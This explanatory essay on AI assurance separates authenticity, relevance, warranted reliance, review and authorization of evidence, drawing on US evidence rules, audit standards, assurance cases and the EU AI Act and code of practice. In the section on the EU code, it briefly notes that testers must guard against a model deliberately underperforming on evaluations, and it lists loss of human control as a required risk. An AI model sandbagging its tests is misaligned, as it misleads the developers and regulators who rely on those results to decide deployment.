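# Authenticity, relevance, reliance, review and authorization in AI assurance

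## Five questions to ask of evidence about an AI system

AI assurance is the practice of giving people grounds for confidence in claims about an AI system. A developer may claim that its model will not help a novice make a weapon, or a vendor may claim that its hiring software treats men and women alike. Buyers, regulators and the officials who decide whether a system goes into use can seldom check such claims themselves, so they depend on evidence from other people, such as test results, logs, audit reports and signed statements. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. It also distinguishes trust from justified trust, which must rest on reliable evidence.

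"Reliable evidence" covers a good deal, though, and things can go wrong at several points between the test and the decision. Someone can forge a log. A genuine log can come from a test that has little to do with the claim. A result that does bear on the claim can still be too weak to act on when a mistake would be expensive. An outside expert can read the whole file and object to it, and the file will still truthfully carry a note that an outside expert read it. Then an official with the power to approve the system can approve it anyway. Hence five separate questions:

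| Question | A yes means | A yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The evidence is what its supplier claims it is: it comes from the stated source and test, and nobody has altered it or reported it selectively | Whether the test has any bearing on the claim |
| Relevance | The evidence, if authentic, supports the particular claim about the particular system, to a greater or lesser degree | Whether the support is strong enough to act on |
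| Warranted reliance | A given party has good enough grounds to act on the claim, considering what an error would cost | Whether a party with more to lose has good enough grounds, and whether anyone has decided anything |
| Review | Someone other than the author of the claim examined it | What the reviewer found |
| Authorization | Someone entitled to decide has decided that the system may go into use | Whether the evidence supported the decision |

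Authenticity and relevance are properties of evidence. Whether reliance is warranted also depends on who is acting and what they stand to lose, so the same test report can justify a purchase by one company and be far from sufficient for another. Review and authorization are events, and a complete record shows whether they happened, even to someone who doesn't understand the test. They are therefore the easiest of the five to document, which makes it tempting to substitute them for the other three.

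Lawyers, auditors and safety engineers drew most of these lines long before anyone needed them for AI.

### Evidence in court

The US Federal Rules of Evidence cover relevance and authenticity in separate rules. Under Rule 401, reproduced in Indiana University's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence*, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case, which is a low bar. Courts generally admit relevant evidence, but a jury may give it almost no weight. *Federal Rule of Evidence 401*, Pace University's page for student advocates, makes this distinction between admissibility and weight.

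Rule 901 covers authentication. As worded in Indiana University's *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, it requires the side offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that side claims. This evidence can come from a witness who recognizes the item or an expert who compares it with a known specimen. For the output of a process or system, the text in the U.S. Code (2011) allows a description of the process together with a showing that it produces an accurate result. Authentication does not establish what the item proves. A photograph may show the defendant's car, as the prosecutor claims, but have nothing to do with the robbery.

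Rule 702 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) sets a further requirement for expert opinion. The side calling an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. A genuine report by a real expert on the point in dispute can still fail this test.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has begun to apply the distinction between authenticity and reliability to machines. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) discusses a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence and states that the accompanying note should explain how the new rule relates to the existing ground for authenticating machine output. Proof that a printout came from a particular system would not establish that the output is reliable. Where nobody can explain how a machine-learning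 system reached its output, the side offering it could show how the developer trained the system and cite validation studies that establish a low error rate.

### Evidence in an audit

Financial auditors use finer distinctions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues ISA 500, the global standard on audit evidence, and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023) is the Irish regulator's edition. Auditors must obtain evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which means both relevant and reliable. Collecting more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

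In an audit, evidence is relevant to a particular assertion in the accounts. Evidence that the stock in a warehouse exists does not show what the stock is worth. Relevance also depends on the direction of the test. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can check the debts recorded in the ledger. An auditor who suspects understatement has to look at later payments and unpaid invoices instead, because the missing debts are not in the ledger. Much AI evidence has a direction too. For example, a log of the attacks that a safety filter blocked gives little information about the attacks it let through.

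Reliability is about where information came from and in what circumstances. IAASA's rules of thumb are that original documents are better than photocopies, and that what the auditor observes directly is better than what someone reports. Independent sources outside the company are usually better than internal ones, although an independent source may not know the subject. How much evidence is enough depends on the risk that the accounts contain a material error, and the auditor can stop gathering it once the risk of giving a wrong opinion is acceptably low. This is close to warranted reliance, except that the auditor's calculation depends more on the chance of an error than on how much the error would harm a particular reader.

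A companion standard, the IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013), covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, so it applies to subjects far from accounting. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), taken from the Australian counterpart, defines this work as gathering evidence and stating a finding that should "enhance the degree of confidence of the intended users", who do not include the party responsible for the subject matter. Under this definition, confidence is a matter of degree and belongs to particular users, so a practitioner can do the job properly and raise a user's confidence, but not to the level that user needs before acting.

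### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Safety engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft, where testing alone can never be enough. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the arithmetic for aircraft, where catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is only about 50%. Testing to the required level would take around 115,000 years. Certification is possible because engineers also know how they designed and checked the software. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, then after *n* hours without failure they can expect about ten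 times *n* more.

The argument linking a test to a claim matters as much as the test. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, values assurance cases because they explain why the evidence supports the claim, which a collection of tests or documents alone does not do.

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's version of the method, is stricter than most about the step from evidence to claim, which it splits in two. The evidence first supports a measured claim, for example that tests covered the code to a demanding standard and found no faults. From that, the engineer derives a useful claim, for example that the code has no unreachable parts. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarizes the measured claim as what the evidence is and the useful claim as what it means. The engineer has to state the theory that connects the two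 claims and may have to defend it with a separate argument.

During World War II, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favor armoring the fuselage. The counts were genuine and accurate, but they included only planes that had survived. They measured where a plane could take damage and still get home, and planes with heavy engine damage had not returned. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armor where there were no holes.

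Assurance 2.0 also has a way to ask how much a piece of evidence adds. A reader may be confident in a claim after seeing the evidence merely because she was confident before. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore look at the change. One measure, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the posterior probability (after the evidence) divided by the prior probability (before it). Another, from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

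log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

where E is the evidence and C the claim. The fraction inside is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. At a ratio of 1 the evidence is worthless, however impressive it looks.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) illustrates this with a test oracle, which engineers use to judge whether a test outcome is correct. The engineers validated the oracle extensively on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed "a little". A sound oracle and an unsound one could both have done well on the old version. Unless the engineers can show more about how the oracle works, the earlier validation is not evidence that it is sound for the new version. AI developers who modify a model after testing it face much the same problem.

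The method also addresses the other questions. Assessors review the developers' case without rebuilding it, and whoever decides on deployment can justify the decision in a separate document called a sentencing statement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which works through a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, concludes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds for how strong the evidence must be, based on the context and the risks of a decision to deploy.

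It is doubtful that full assurance cases suit AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large language model. *Accountable partial understanding* adds that the traditional method assumes the system and the body of evidence are fairly stable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that AI developers make limited and inconsistent use of safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. But the difference between a measured claim and a useful one applies even to a single test result, without a full assurance case.

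### A signed log and a release decision

In an invented example, a developer wants to release a model and offers a regulator one piece of evidence, a log showing that the model passed a safety test. The log is signed with a testing laboratory's cryptographic key, and the signature is valid. The log identifies the model that the developer plans to release, and the laboratory ran the test once and reported what happened. The evidence is authentic, and cryptographic methods can make parts of that conclusion very secure.

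The log shows that the model passed a test, but the regulator needs to know whether the model is safe. Before seeing the log, the regulator puts the probability that it is safe at 0.70. Safe models pass this test 95% of the time and unsafe models 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. Because the ratio is greater than 1, the log is relevant evidence that the model is safe.

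Among 1,000 such models, 700 would be safe and 300 unsafe. Of these, 665 safe models and 180 unsafe ones would pass. A pass therefore raises the regulator's probability that the model is safe from 0.70 to 665 / 845, or about 0.79. The odds in favor of safety rise from 2.33:1 to 3.69:1. On Keynes's measure, using base-ten logarithms, this evidence scores 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case that scores 0.26 and find even that "rather lukewarm".

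Now suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs nine times as much as releasing a safe one gains. Write *p* for the probability that the model is safe, and count the gain from a good release as 1. Release pays on average only if

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 9,

which means that *p* has to exceed 0.90. At 0.79 the regulator would expect to lose about 1.1 times what a good release is worth. The evidence is authentic and relevant, and it does not warrant release.

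A more discriminating test could change that. If unsafe models passed it less than a quarter of the time, one pass would be enough to raise the probability above 0.90. Three independent passes of the existing test would also raise it to just over 0.90, but repeated passes would probably not be independent, because whatever let an unsafe model pass once may well let it pass again. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, one that would be surprising given only what the assessor has already seen.

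The answer also depends on who is asking. A research group that wants to study the model on an isolated computer might lose only twice as much from an unsafe model as it gains from a safe one. Its threshold would be two-thirds, so the same log would be enough.

Suppose next that the regulator brings in an outside reviewer. She checks the signature, agrees that the test is relevant to safety, repeats the arithmetic and reports that 0.79 falls short of 0.90. The official with the legal power to decide reads her negative review and authorizes the release anyway. He may judge the potential harm to be smaller than she does, or be under pressure from a minister. The model is now authorized, but the probability that it is safe is still 0.79. If the evidence had raised the probability to 0.99 and the official had made no decision, the model would not have been authorized.

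Such numbers are rarely available in real cases. To learn that unsafe models pass 60% of the time, someone would need many models already known to be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby usually do not advise putting figures on these measures, and think that rough grades such as low, medium and high are mostly sufficient. The example still holds with grades instead of numbers, because a test that many unsafe models would pass is too weak a support for safety to justify a step that could go badly wrong.

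### Separation, presumption and conflation

A law, a company policy, an audit scheme or a technical design can handle any two of the five questions in one of three ways. Three hypothetical rules for the signed log illustrate these.

The first rule separates the questions. A technician checks the signature, a scientist writes down what a pass implies about the model in its intended use, and a named official decides whether to release the model and gives reasons.

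Under the second rule, a model with a genuine signed pass counts as safe enough to release unless the regulator produces evidence that it isn't. The rule links authenticity to reliance through a presumption, which is an openly stated rule that a yes to one question counts as a yes to another until someone rebuts it. Given the numbers above, one could think the second rule is a bad one, but its effect is clear.

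The third rule permits the release of "verified safe" models, but verification consists of checking the signature. This is conflation, which means treating a yes to one question as a yes to another without stating a reason. Because "verified" referred to both the log's authenticity and the model's safety, nobody had to argue that a genuine log makes a model safe.

To apply the test to a real framework, an assessor finds the point where somebody acts on an answer and identifies which question it answered. If that question differs from the one now at issue, the assessor looks for a reason that connects them. A reason specific to the case keeps the questions separate. A general rule counts as a presumption only if the framework states it openly and provides some way to overturn it. If there is neither a case-specific reason nor such a presumption, the framework conflates the two questions. A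 framework that never raises a question has a gap, which becomes conflation only when the framework proceeds as though someone had answered yes.

The same framework can get different verdicts on different pairs of questions. The verdicts concern the reasoning and do not measure safety, since an agency can distinguish all five questions and still approve a dangerous system.

### Overlap and shortcuts

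One complaint about this scheme is that the questions overlap. Auditors treat authenticity as part of reliability. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a paper from the Australian auditing standards board, summarizes proposed revisions to ISA 500 that list authenticity as one attribute of reliable information, along with accuracy, completeness, absence of bias and credibility. Authenticity also overlaps with relevance, since a forged log, for example, gives no reason to think a model is safe. American law makes this connection, and the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code call authentication and identification "a special aspect of relevancy".

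The answers depend on one another. Suppose that in the invented case the laboratory had run the test five times and handed over one pass. The signature would still be valid, but in five independent tries an unsafe model will pass at least once 99% of the time, and a safe model practically always. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 1.58 to 1.01, and the log provides almost no evidence that the model is safe. This selective reporting is a failure of authenticity, and the regulator would discover it only by asking whether there were other runs, since a single signed log looks the same either way. A failure of authenticity can undermine the answers to the other questions, but establishing authenticity doesn't settle them. The definition of relevance includes the words "if authentic" so that an assessor can consider the two separately.

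The boundaries between these questions are partly a matter of choice. Selective reporting could fall under relevance instead, and Rule 901 allows accuracy to count toward authenticating machine output. A framework only needs to address each question somewhere. The link from evidence to claim is still distinct enough to measure. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for evidence about the decisions of AI agents, degrades the evidence in controlled ways and scores the resulting overclaims.

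A more practical complaint is that institutions need shortcuts, because few trials or audits would finish without them. Under Rule 901, a court can accept a document at least 20 years old as genuine if its condition raises no suspicion and it was in a place where such a document would likely be. Long-standing guidance lets auditors accept a company's records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise.

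This is a good objection to demanding full separation everywhere, which is why an openly stated presumption gets its own verdict. But it only weakly defends conflation, because people who leave a shortcut unstated tend to settle on whatever is convenient. The security firm NCC Group's *Goal-based regulation* describes how "safe enough" can come to mean only what people can most easily measure. This can happen without anyone deciding to treat that measurement as a substitute for safety.

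Auditors are now questioning their written presumption that records and documents are genuine. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that the board's revised fraud standard drops wording that could undermine professional skepticism. The revised standard applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) announcement. Further proposals from the IAASB (2026) would strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. According to AUASB, they would also delete the phrase about "accepting records and documents as genuine" from the general auditing standard. Auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every individual record.

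## The EU AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by the risks of their use. It bans a few practices, leaves most systems alone and puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Before selling such software in the EU, a company will have to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal or technical requirements. This obligation was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2, 2027.

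Conformity assessment comes from product law, where it is the basis for the CE mark on toys and medical devices. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the New Legislative Framework, a common template for EU product laws. Because the Act follows this template, a manufacturer whose medical device contains AI can have the device and the AI assessed together.

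### From risk assessment to technical file

Under the Act, a company that builds a tool to read job applications and rank the applicants is a provider, and the employers who use the tool are deployers. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Article 6 does not allow this for systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their work history is hard to describe as anything other than profiling.

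Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the tool's life. The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Suppose it decides that shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women may differ by at most five percentage points, then measures a three-point gap on 10,000 past applications for office jobs in Germany. Because the company set the threshold first, it could not have raised it after a bad result. But it chose the five points itself, since the Act doesn't specify an acceptable gap. It also decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, although rejected applicants would suffer much of the harm from an error.

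Article 10 requires the data to be relevant to the tool's purpose, sufficiently representative, and suited to the setting in which employers will use the tool. Of all the Act's requirements, this is the closest to a test of relevance. For example, a genuine result for German office workers may be weak evidence about nurses in Spain.

The provider collects all this in a technical file. Annex IV, in the text archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act*, lists the contents, which include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The dates and signatures help establish authenticity, and requiring all reports should stop a company from filing only the one good run out of five. Article 12 separately requires the tool to record events automatically while in use, so that someone can later trace what it did. The Act does not require providers to sign these records cryptographically,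 and a provider of hiring software need not let any outsider check for missing runs before the sale. A provider does risk a fine if it responds to an authority's request with misleading information.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and a statement of who is responsible for what. This makes it more likely that the company ran its tests properly, but it is evidence about the company, and a well-run company can still build a tool that ranks people badly. The Omnibus lets smaller companies meet parts of this requirement and complete the technical file in a simplified way.

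### Internal control or a notified body

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses its own tool, and the people who built the tool may do the assessment. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, then examines the technical file to decide whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, from risk management and data to human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the file.

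Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and then the technical file. A notified body is an organization, usually private, that a national authority has designated after checking its competence and independence. It can obtain the training and test data if it needs them, and can ask for more evidence or tests. If it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model, including its parameters. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Periodic audits of the quality management system follow. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the procedure largely mirrors Module H1, one of the EU's standard procedures for products.

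Article 43 determines who has to use which procedure:

| High-risk system | Procedure | Notified body | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | Annex VI or VII, at the provider's choice | Optional | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems whose provider has not | Annex VII | Required | December 2, 2027 |
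| The other uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | Annex VI | None | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the Act's requirements | Depends on that law | August 2, 2028 |

The provider of the CV tool therefore has no choice of procedure. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires internal control for hiring systems whether or not a technical standard exists. This is a little odd, because the provider of a biometric system must use an outside assessor when there is no standard, while the provider of a hiring system still assesses itself, with less to assess the system against.

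A certificate from a notified body lasts at most four years for Annex III uses and five for regulated products, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. Hiring software never receives such a certificate, so only a public authority can intervene later.

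A substantial modification requires a new assessment under either procedure. This partly addresses the problem of using old test results for a changed model. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are exempt if the provider planned them and described them in the original file. Under internal control, the provider is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

### Declaration, CE mark and registration

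After the assessment, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. The declaration is an attestation, a signed statement that something is true. It identifies the company as the source of the claim that the tool complies and makes the company legally responsible for that compliance, but the evidence for the claim remains in the file.

The provider then affixes the CE mark, which the Act defines as the provider's own indication that the system conforms. For software, the mark can be digital. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer who knows this can tell whether an outsider examined the system. The mark on a CV-screening tool will have no number, because no notified body takes part in its assessment.

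The company then registers itself and the tool in an EU database, most of which is public. This makes the tool easier to find and question. No official has to approve the entry before sales begin.

### Who authorizes the tool

No official has to approve the tool earlier either. The company writes the claim, examines it and decides to sell the tool, and an employer then decides to use it. The decisions to sell and to use both count as authorization, since the law leaves them to the provider and the deployer. For hiring software, the Act doesn't require authorization by a public body or review by anyone other than the author of the claim. Self-declaration therefore allows authorization without review, rather than merging the two.

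A general rule links the evidence to the sale. A provider that concludes its system conforms and completes the formalities may sell it anywhere in the EU until an authority objects. This link is a presumption because the rule is public and authorities can overturn the result. The absence of outside review is a gap, which becomes conflation when a vendor presents the CE mark as official approval or a buyer mistakes it for that.

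For biometric systems under Annex VII, review and the decision to sell are separate events, although a refusal by the notified body blocks the sale. The Omnibus brings them closer together for some systems supervised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models. Where such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. According to the EU's amending regulation, these assessments verify that systems comply and "may be placed on the market". The same procedure therefore produces both a finding of compliance and permission to sell, though the permission still depends on stated requirements.

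Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, expressly authorize the use of a specific system in its own country before the system's assessment is finished. The authority must have an exceptional reason, such as public security or the protection of life and health, and must conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The authorization lasts for a limited time while the assessment continues. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In an emergency, the police or civil protection services can start using a system first and request authorization during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

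A CV tool would be very unlikely to qualify under Article 46. But that article requires an identifiable official to decide about a particular system and have grounds for the decision, whereas the ordinary procedure only requires that the steps be completed.

### Harmonised standards and the delay

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, "sufficiently representative" data could mean many things. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, so that providers know in advance what an authority will accept. European standards organizations write these standards at the Commission's request, and they take legal effect when the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

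Suppose a future standard specified how to measure differences in shortlisting rates and how large a sample to use. Our company could follow it and point to the result, and an authority that disagreed would have to explain why the tool still fell short. Under Article 79, the reasons an authority may give for acting against a system include shortcomings in the harmonised standards themselves.

Under Article 42, a system is also presumed to meet the Act's requirement about settings if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the particular setting where it will be used. The Omnibus added that systems meeting certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. "Deemed" leaves less room for rebuttal than "presumed", although an authority could still challenge the underlying cybersecurity assessment.

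Most of the standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The Commission then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards organizations missed both dates. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, which covers quality management systems in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026. The rest were still in development later that month.

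One published standard on quality management does not help much with the CV tool itself. The European Commission's standardization request describes the Article 40 presumption of conformity as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those on data and accuracy, as far as the standards address them, but quality management is in Article 17. A provider that fully follows the new standard may be well organised, but it still has no harmonised standard for deciding whether its tool is accurate enough or its data representative.

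The missing standards were one reason for the Digital Omnibus. Legislators also cited delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The amended Article 113 postpones the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't formally cover Article 43, which is in a different part of the Act, but there are no requirements to assess systems against until those rules apply.

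The Omnibus also exempts older products from the assessment. If the company lawfully sells its first copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without any assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on August 2, 2030. For some time, then, a private employer may be able to choose between a CE-marked tool and an older, equally legal one without the mark.

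The designation of notified bodies is also behind schedule, although the rules for it have applied since August 2025. The Omnibus doesn't state how many bodies have been designated, but its transitional rule suggests that legislators did not expect enough of them in time. Under that rule, bodies that already assess products under other EU laws may assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. Within Annex III, only biometric systems need notified bodies, so a shortage would not delay the CV tool.

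### Relying on the CE mark

An employer who buys the tool gets the CE mark and the instructions for use, which must state the tool's accuracy and how it was measured. The provider keeps the technical file and shows it to authorities on request. Before passing a system on, importers and distributors must check, among other things, that it bears the mark and comes with its declaration of conformity and instructions. Importers must also verify that the provider carried out the assessment. These checks establish that the steps took place, but they do not assess the quality of the evidence.

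The employer may therefore rely on the mark only to show that an identifiable company claims the tool conforms and has accepted responsibility for that claim. The claim has some value because a false declaration exposes the company to penalties. The mark is also legally enough for the employer to use the tool, since the Act does not require employers to repeat the provider's tests.

The mark does not establish that the tool will work for this employer's applicants. If the instructions describe it as suitable for job applications in general, a Spanish hospital hiring nurses gets the same mark as a German insurer hiring clerks, although the test on 10,000 office applications is much better evidence for the insurer. An outside assessor might have objected to that description. An employer with 300 applicants for one job also loses little when the tool drops a good candidate, because others remain,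 while the candidate loses the chance of the job. Evidence strong enough to justify the employer in buying the tool may therefore be too weak to justify the applicant in trusting the outcome.

Deployers have duties under Article 26 even when a tool carries the mark. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the tool, and make sure that the input data they control suit its purpose. If they have reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. High-risk status does not make a use lawful under other legislation, so an employer whose marked tool discriminates can still breach equality law.

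The European Commission's *Article 82* separates conformity from safety most explicitly. It applies when a market surveillance authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. For example, the CV tool might meet every requirement and still lead thousands of employers to screen out people with gaps in their work history after an illness. The authority has to consult the national body responsible for fundamental rights, and then require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk. The Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified.

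Complying with the Act is no defense against such an order. The legislators evidently accepted that a system could meet all its requirements and still be unsafe to use as it stands. An employer who learns of such a problem can't reasonably dismiss it because the tool has a CE mark.

### The dispute over presumptions

The case for this arrangement is mostly practical. A provider that follows a published standard can predict what authorities in 27 countries will accept, and doesn't have to argue in each one over what "representative" means. The Omnibus similarly argues that further standards for companies subject to both the AI Act and product law would reduce legal uncertainty, duplicate testing and cost, particularly for small firms. Sending every hiring tool to a notified body would add fees and probably a queue. On this view, authorities should let products onto the market under a clear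 rule and concentrate public effort on the ones that cause problems.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and sees the Omnibus changes as a mostly cosmetic way of buying time.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that product-law procedures may suit AI badly, and that relying on them distorts the classification of risk. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law governing that product already requires a third-party assessment. Legislators decided when to require one with the hazards of toys or medical devices in mind, so the AI may add dangers of its own without changing the classification. Jacobs and colleagues also report a common complaint in the literature that private assessment bodies have contracts with the companies they assess. This objection has some merit, but it does not apply to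 hiring software, for which the Act provides no outside assessment.

If following a standard creates a presumption of legality, the people who draft it in effect decide what "accurate enough" means, and no parliament decides this directly. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, reports a request that the Commission make the drafting process more open.

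The defense of light initial checks is strongest where the presumption of conformity is easy to rebut. Later market surveillance can make up for those checks only if authorities have the staff and skill to find bad systems, and according to the Omnibus, member states were late in establishing those authorities. Complaints may not lead the authorities to the problem, because an applicant whom a tool has wrongly rejected may never learn why.

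Article 43 lets the Commission apply all or part of the Annex VII procedure to hiring and the other self-assessed uses. The Commission would have to consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little direct evidence on the first question until providers start using internal control for systems sold under the new rules.

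## The EU code for general-purpose models and California's SB 53

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, but does not require a conformity assessment for them. Under both the Act and California's SB 53, developers judge the risk themselves and the state checks afterwards. The two regimes differ in how much a developer has to justify and in what the state can do if it disagrees.

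The heaviest EU duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Developers can meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. In a statement published with the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

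### The framework and the risk analysis

A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework, a policy for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. The framework must set out how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will need at each level of risk, and when it expects its models to reach a higher level. The company must also state in the framework whether anyone outside it, such as a government, influences the decision to go ahead.

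Once a model is on the market, the company must review the framework at least every 12 months. The review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The code treats these as separate findings, which is useful because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly.

The company must analyze four risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for others. For each risk, it gathers background information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a probability range with a damage figure in euros, or a word such as "moderate".

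The rules on testing address relevance. Tests must have external validity, meaning that their results indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Testers must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Otherwise, a low score on a weapons test might only reflect poor prompting.

### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

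For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then compares its results with the tiers, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If so, it may keep developing, selling or using the model. If not, it must take steps such as holding the model back or adding safeguards, then repeat the assessment.

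Suppose a company worries that its new model could help novices make a biological weapon. It sets a tier at a 15-percentage-point rise in the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in task. It then gives the task to 100 novices with the model, of whom 20 succeed, and 100 without it, of whom 14 succeed. The gain is six points, well below the tier. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 16, so the model might still be above the tier.

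The code's safety margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment, so the company would struggle to justify release on this study alone. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 11 points, and the case for release would be much stronger.

This comes close to a test of warranted reliance, because the margin must also suit the risk. But the company chooses both the 15 points and the margin, and most of the people whom an attack would harm have no say in either. The provider of a CV-screening tool is equally free to set its own threshold, but far less is at stake.

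### The model report and outside evaluators

Before putting the model on the market, the company writes a model report for the AI Office. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made its decision. In the invented case, the company might write that its reasoning no longer holds if users can connect the model to automated laboratory equipment. If such a condition arises, the company must update the report.

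The report must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, so a company cannot file only the best of several runs. For each relevant test, the company supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office requests them. These samples are a modest check on authenticity because officials can see whether a test looked the way the company described it, although the company draws the samples itself.

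The code also requires review by qualified outside evaluators, who must test the model in addition to the company's own staff. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company and free to reach their own conclusions. They must also have adequate time, for example at least 20 business days, and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

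A company that looks hard for evaluators and finds none can go ahead without them, but it must count their absence as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This sensibly connects review to reliance, since a missing review weakens the case for release.

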